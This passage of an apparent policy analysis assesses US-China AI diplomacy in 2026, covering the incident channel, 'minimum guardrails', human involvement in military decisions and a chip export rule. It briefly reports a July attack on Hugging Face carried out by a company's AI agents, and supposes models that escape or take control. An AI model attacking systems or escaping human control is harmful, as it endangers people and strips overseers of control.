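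AI was seventh of the eight items on China's list. The list ended with a separate note that the two countries' armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That memorandum is about avoiding clashes between the two militaries, and the note does not connect it to AI.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued its new working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating.

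### What Washington means by "super intelligence"

The American name for the talks is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean any AI, including simple chatbots, rather than the technology that Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others wanted to prohibit in October 2025. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) traces the term to Trump's social media posts about his dislike of the word "AI".

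The name "SI Dialogue" is therefore no evidence that either government is worried about superintelligence. Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese leaders and state-backed media had called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States.

The White House reported that both leaders had accepted the new term "super intelligence", but Chinese officials kept writing "AI" in their English texts. After the Shenzhen meeting, a Xinhua article reported that Xi spoke of "AI" and Trump of "super intelligence".

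The term "SI" also makes American statements harder to interpret. When Trump says he and Xi discussed SI, he may mean machines that could outthink humanity or just the AI industry.

### A channel for undefined incidents

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

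The July attack on Hugging Face shows why the definition matters. Another company's agents carried it out, and no government had ordered it. The American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, and officials could have disagreed about whether the attack qualified. Bessent had called it the responsibility of OpenAI's management. On that view, Washington might have had no reason to alert Beijing, even though developers in both countries use Hugging Face.

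A government would also have reasons to stay silent. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, warning Washington would reveal how capable the model was and how badly the laboratory had secured it. Washington would have the same reasons not to tell Beijing about an American laboratory's failure. The other government might never find out unless the model attacked someone who reported it publicly.

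By early December 2026 the United States and China had announced a channel for warning each other about AI, but no obligation to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union went further during the Cold War. They opened a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they signed a separate agreement that obliged each to notify the other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war.

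At least one influential Chinese commentator saw the problem. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a post in early October about what the November talks should cover, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side had told the account that time was very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The post suggests three:

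- Which risks count as major, and which behaviour by a model counts as serious loss of control?
- Which incidents must each side report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what happens if it doesn't?
- How can China take a full part in discussions of AI, and how can more countries be heard?

An agreement along the lines of the first two would do well on all three tests, because it would name loss of control, impose a duty and set consequences for breaking it. The post also mentions models that escape, but it is commentary by a well-connected account, not an agenda the two governments had agreed on.

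The third question would probably meet resistance in Washington. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### The exchange due in November

Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He hoped the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the need to deal with new kinds of risk would grow as the technology advanced.

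This is more specific than anything in the September texts, and it relates to the tests scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety had long asked for. However, Bessent was describing an exchange of methods, and a company in either country could ignore the results.

Neither government seems to have announced that the exchange took place, who attended or what it covered. In a caption published on 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. The caption accompanied an opinion piece by Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, which argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

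The officials may have met in private. The US government could also count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as keeping the promise, since Bessent had presented that meeting as a way to advance the dialogue. Outsiders can't confirm that the two governments kept their first promise with a date, which was among the easiest to keep.

### Shenzhen: two accounts of one meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Americans reported two results on AI.

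Trump described the first in an interview with NBC. He said that he and Xi both had a strong interest in the subject, and added, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." But they "didn't get into the definition" of these, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance converts sums into yen, so the text may have passed through Japanese and Trump's exact words may have been different.

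On this account, "minimum guardrails" has no specific meaning and could refer to tests before release, a ban on AI help with biological weapons, or merely the incident channel that already existed on paper. The phrase does show a change of tone from September, when Trump wanted to leave everything exactly as it was. But the change was small, since on the day of the meeting he also said he opposed strong regulations to "control and suppress" the technology and would not allow them.

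Bessent reported the second result on CNBC the next day, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in "any military decisions" by SI and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that Bessent considered the agreement one of the trip's main achievements.

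His sentence contains two different rules. One requires people to be involved in *any* military decision, which would prevent a ship's defences from shooting down an incoming missile on their own. The other covers only *major* actions, so it would allow this, but the two governments would have to agree on what is major. Bessent later spoke only of major operations, so he more likely meant the narrower rule. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

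Even the narrow version goes well beyond the agreement Joe Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both governments endorsed the wording in Lima. The Chinese account of Shenzhen is different. In Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions.

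Xinhua also presents the sentence on human control as something Xi said, not as something the two presidents agreed. The same report does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries, so the distinction may be deliberate.

Bessent may be right despite China's silence. Xi's general wish for human control is compatible with a rule about military decisions, and Chinese summaries of such meetings are selective. The Chinese government may also have wanted its armed forces to work out what the commitment required before publishing it. Still, anyone who relied on Xinhua would not know that China had accepted any limit on military AI. The promise is unwritten and only the United States has announced it, so China could easily disregard it.

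### The first meeting of three presidents

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the same day. *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), from the National Committee on US-China Relations, calls their meeting the first summit between the United States, China and Russia.

At a press conference afterwards, Putin said that AI creates both opportunities and threats, and that the three presidents had talked about this. Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper, quotes the remark from the news agency RIA Novosti. In that remark, Putin did not specify any threats or mention an agreement about them.

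The three leaders did reach agreements on energy and nuclear risks but remained divided over Ukraine, Iran and trade, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Taken together, the two reports do not show that the leaders agreed on nuclear risks from AI.

Reporters had little chance to ask Trump about it in Shenzhen. He took no formal questions in China and spoke to the press at the White House the next day, according to *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin* (Ordoñez, 2026).

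Putin's remark shows that AI came up when the leaders of the three most powerful military states met. Taking part was itself an achievement for Russia, which Western governments had kept out of their AI summits since 2023. The remark reveals little about what Putin fears, because he had told Russian schoolchildren nearly the same thing in 2017.

### The chip rule of the same week

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that could not import the best Nvidia chips had been renting time on them in data centres abroad. Under the new rule, advanced chips need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and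 Xi met at the summit.

It could slow some Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. The rule slows only China, which is consistent with wanting to win the race. People who fear extinction might also welcome it for slowing the development of powerful models, but Washington did not present it that way.

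The US administration was also far more precise about chips than about guardrails. The chip rule specifies who needs a licence and for what, and American companies have to obey it. The administration did not define an AI incident or a major military action with the same care, though it had the lawyers to do so. This suggests that chips were the higher priority, although a definition shared with China would have needed China's consent, and a rule for American companies did not.

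Chinese officials and media treated the restrictions as proof of bad faith. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, a China Daily editorial complained that the United States was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. Other countries have made the same complaint. Roytburg reports that Pakistan's representative warned the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the AI organisation that China launched in July, which had 29 member countries.

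Bessent denied that the rivalry would affect the understanding on military decisions, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". He may be right on this point, since both governments expect to gain from having the most advanced models but not from letting a machine start a war.

George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, and that the United States and China might build trust by starting with something easy.

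### How the results do on the three tests

| Result | Who has confirmed it | Does it name loss of control? | Does it bind? | Can it be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to hold a dialogue, May | Both governments | No | No | Only by whether talks take place |
| SI Dialogue or AI Dialogue, September | Both, in nearly identical texts | No, only "risks and benefits" | No | Only if the governments announce the meetings |
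| Incident channel, September | Both | No, "incidents" is undefined | A promise to set it up, no known duty to use it | Hardly, since silence could mean that nothing happened |
| "Minimum guardrails", November | Trump only | No | No | No, there is no definition |
| People involved in major military decisions, November | Bessent only | Partly | No published text | No known method |
| Discussion of AI's threats among three presidents, November | Putin | Not in Putin's remark | Not an agreement | Nothing to check |

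The understanding that commanders should not hand over major military decisions to a machine comes closest to addressing loss of control. But scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao also fear a machine that takes control without anyone having handed it over. An AI system with no authority to launch an attack would still have one less way to cause a catastrophe if it escaped human control.

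It would also be the hardest of the results to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but to check whether a person is involved in a decision, they would need to see software and procedures that no armed force would willingly show a rival. Involvement can also mean very little. An officer counts as involved whether they have ten seconds to approve a machine-generated list of targets or spend a day questioning it.

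The September texts are better evidence than the November reports because both governments published them, though they contain less. In 2026, results that had more to do with human control were less fully recorded in writing.

Few first agreements between rivals would pass all of these tests. The tests are useful here mainly for separating a shared willingness to talk, for which there is good evidence, from a shared fear. Xi has called several times for AI to remain under human control, in his own speeches and in the Chinese accounts of both autumn summits. Bessent has said that human judgment must stay in command. But no text the two governments have agreed on uses the words "loss of control" or mentions extinction.

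### What to expect in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. There they could define "minimum guardrails", put the military understanding into writing, or announce who will answer when the other side sends an alert. Any of these would make the autumn's results easier to judge.

The G20 itself is unlikely to do much about extinction or any other danger from AI. The United States is the host, and according to Stan, it has asked the group not to govern AI. A joint text would also need support from countries that want very different things.

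Previews of the meeting between the two presidents have been mostly about trade. AsiaOne reports that the presidents still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and decide the future of their tariff truce. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". Unlike the guardrails, the truce has an end date, 10 January 2027, which is less than a month after Miami.
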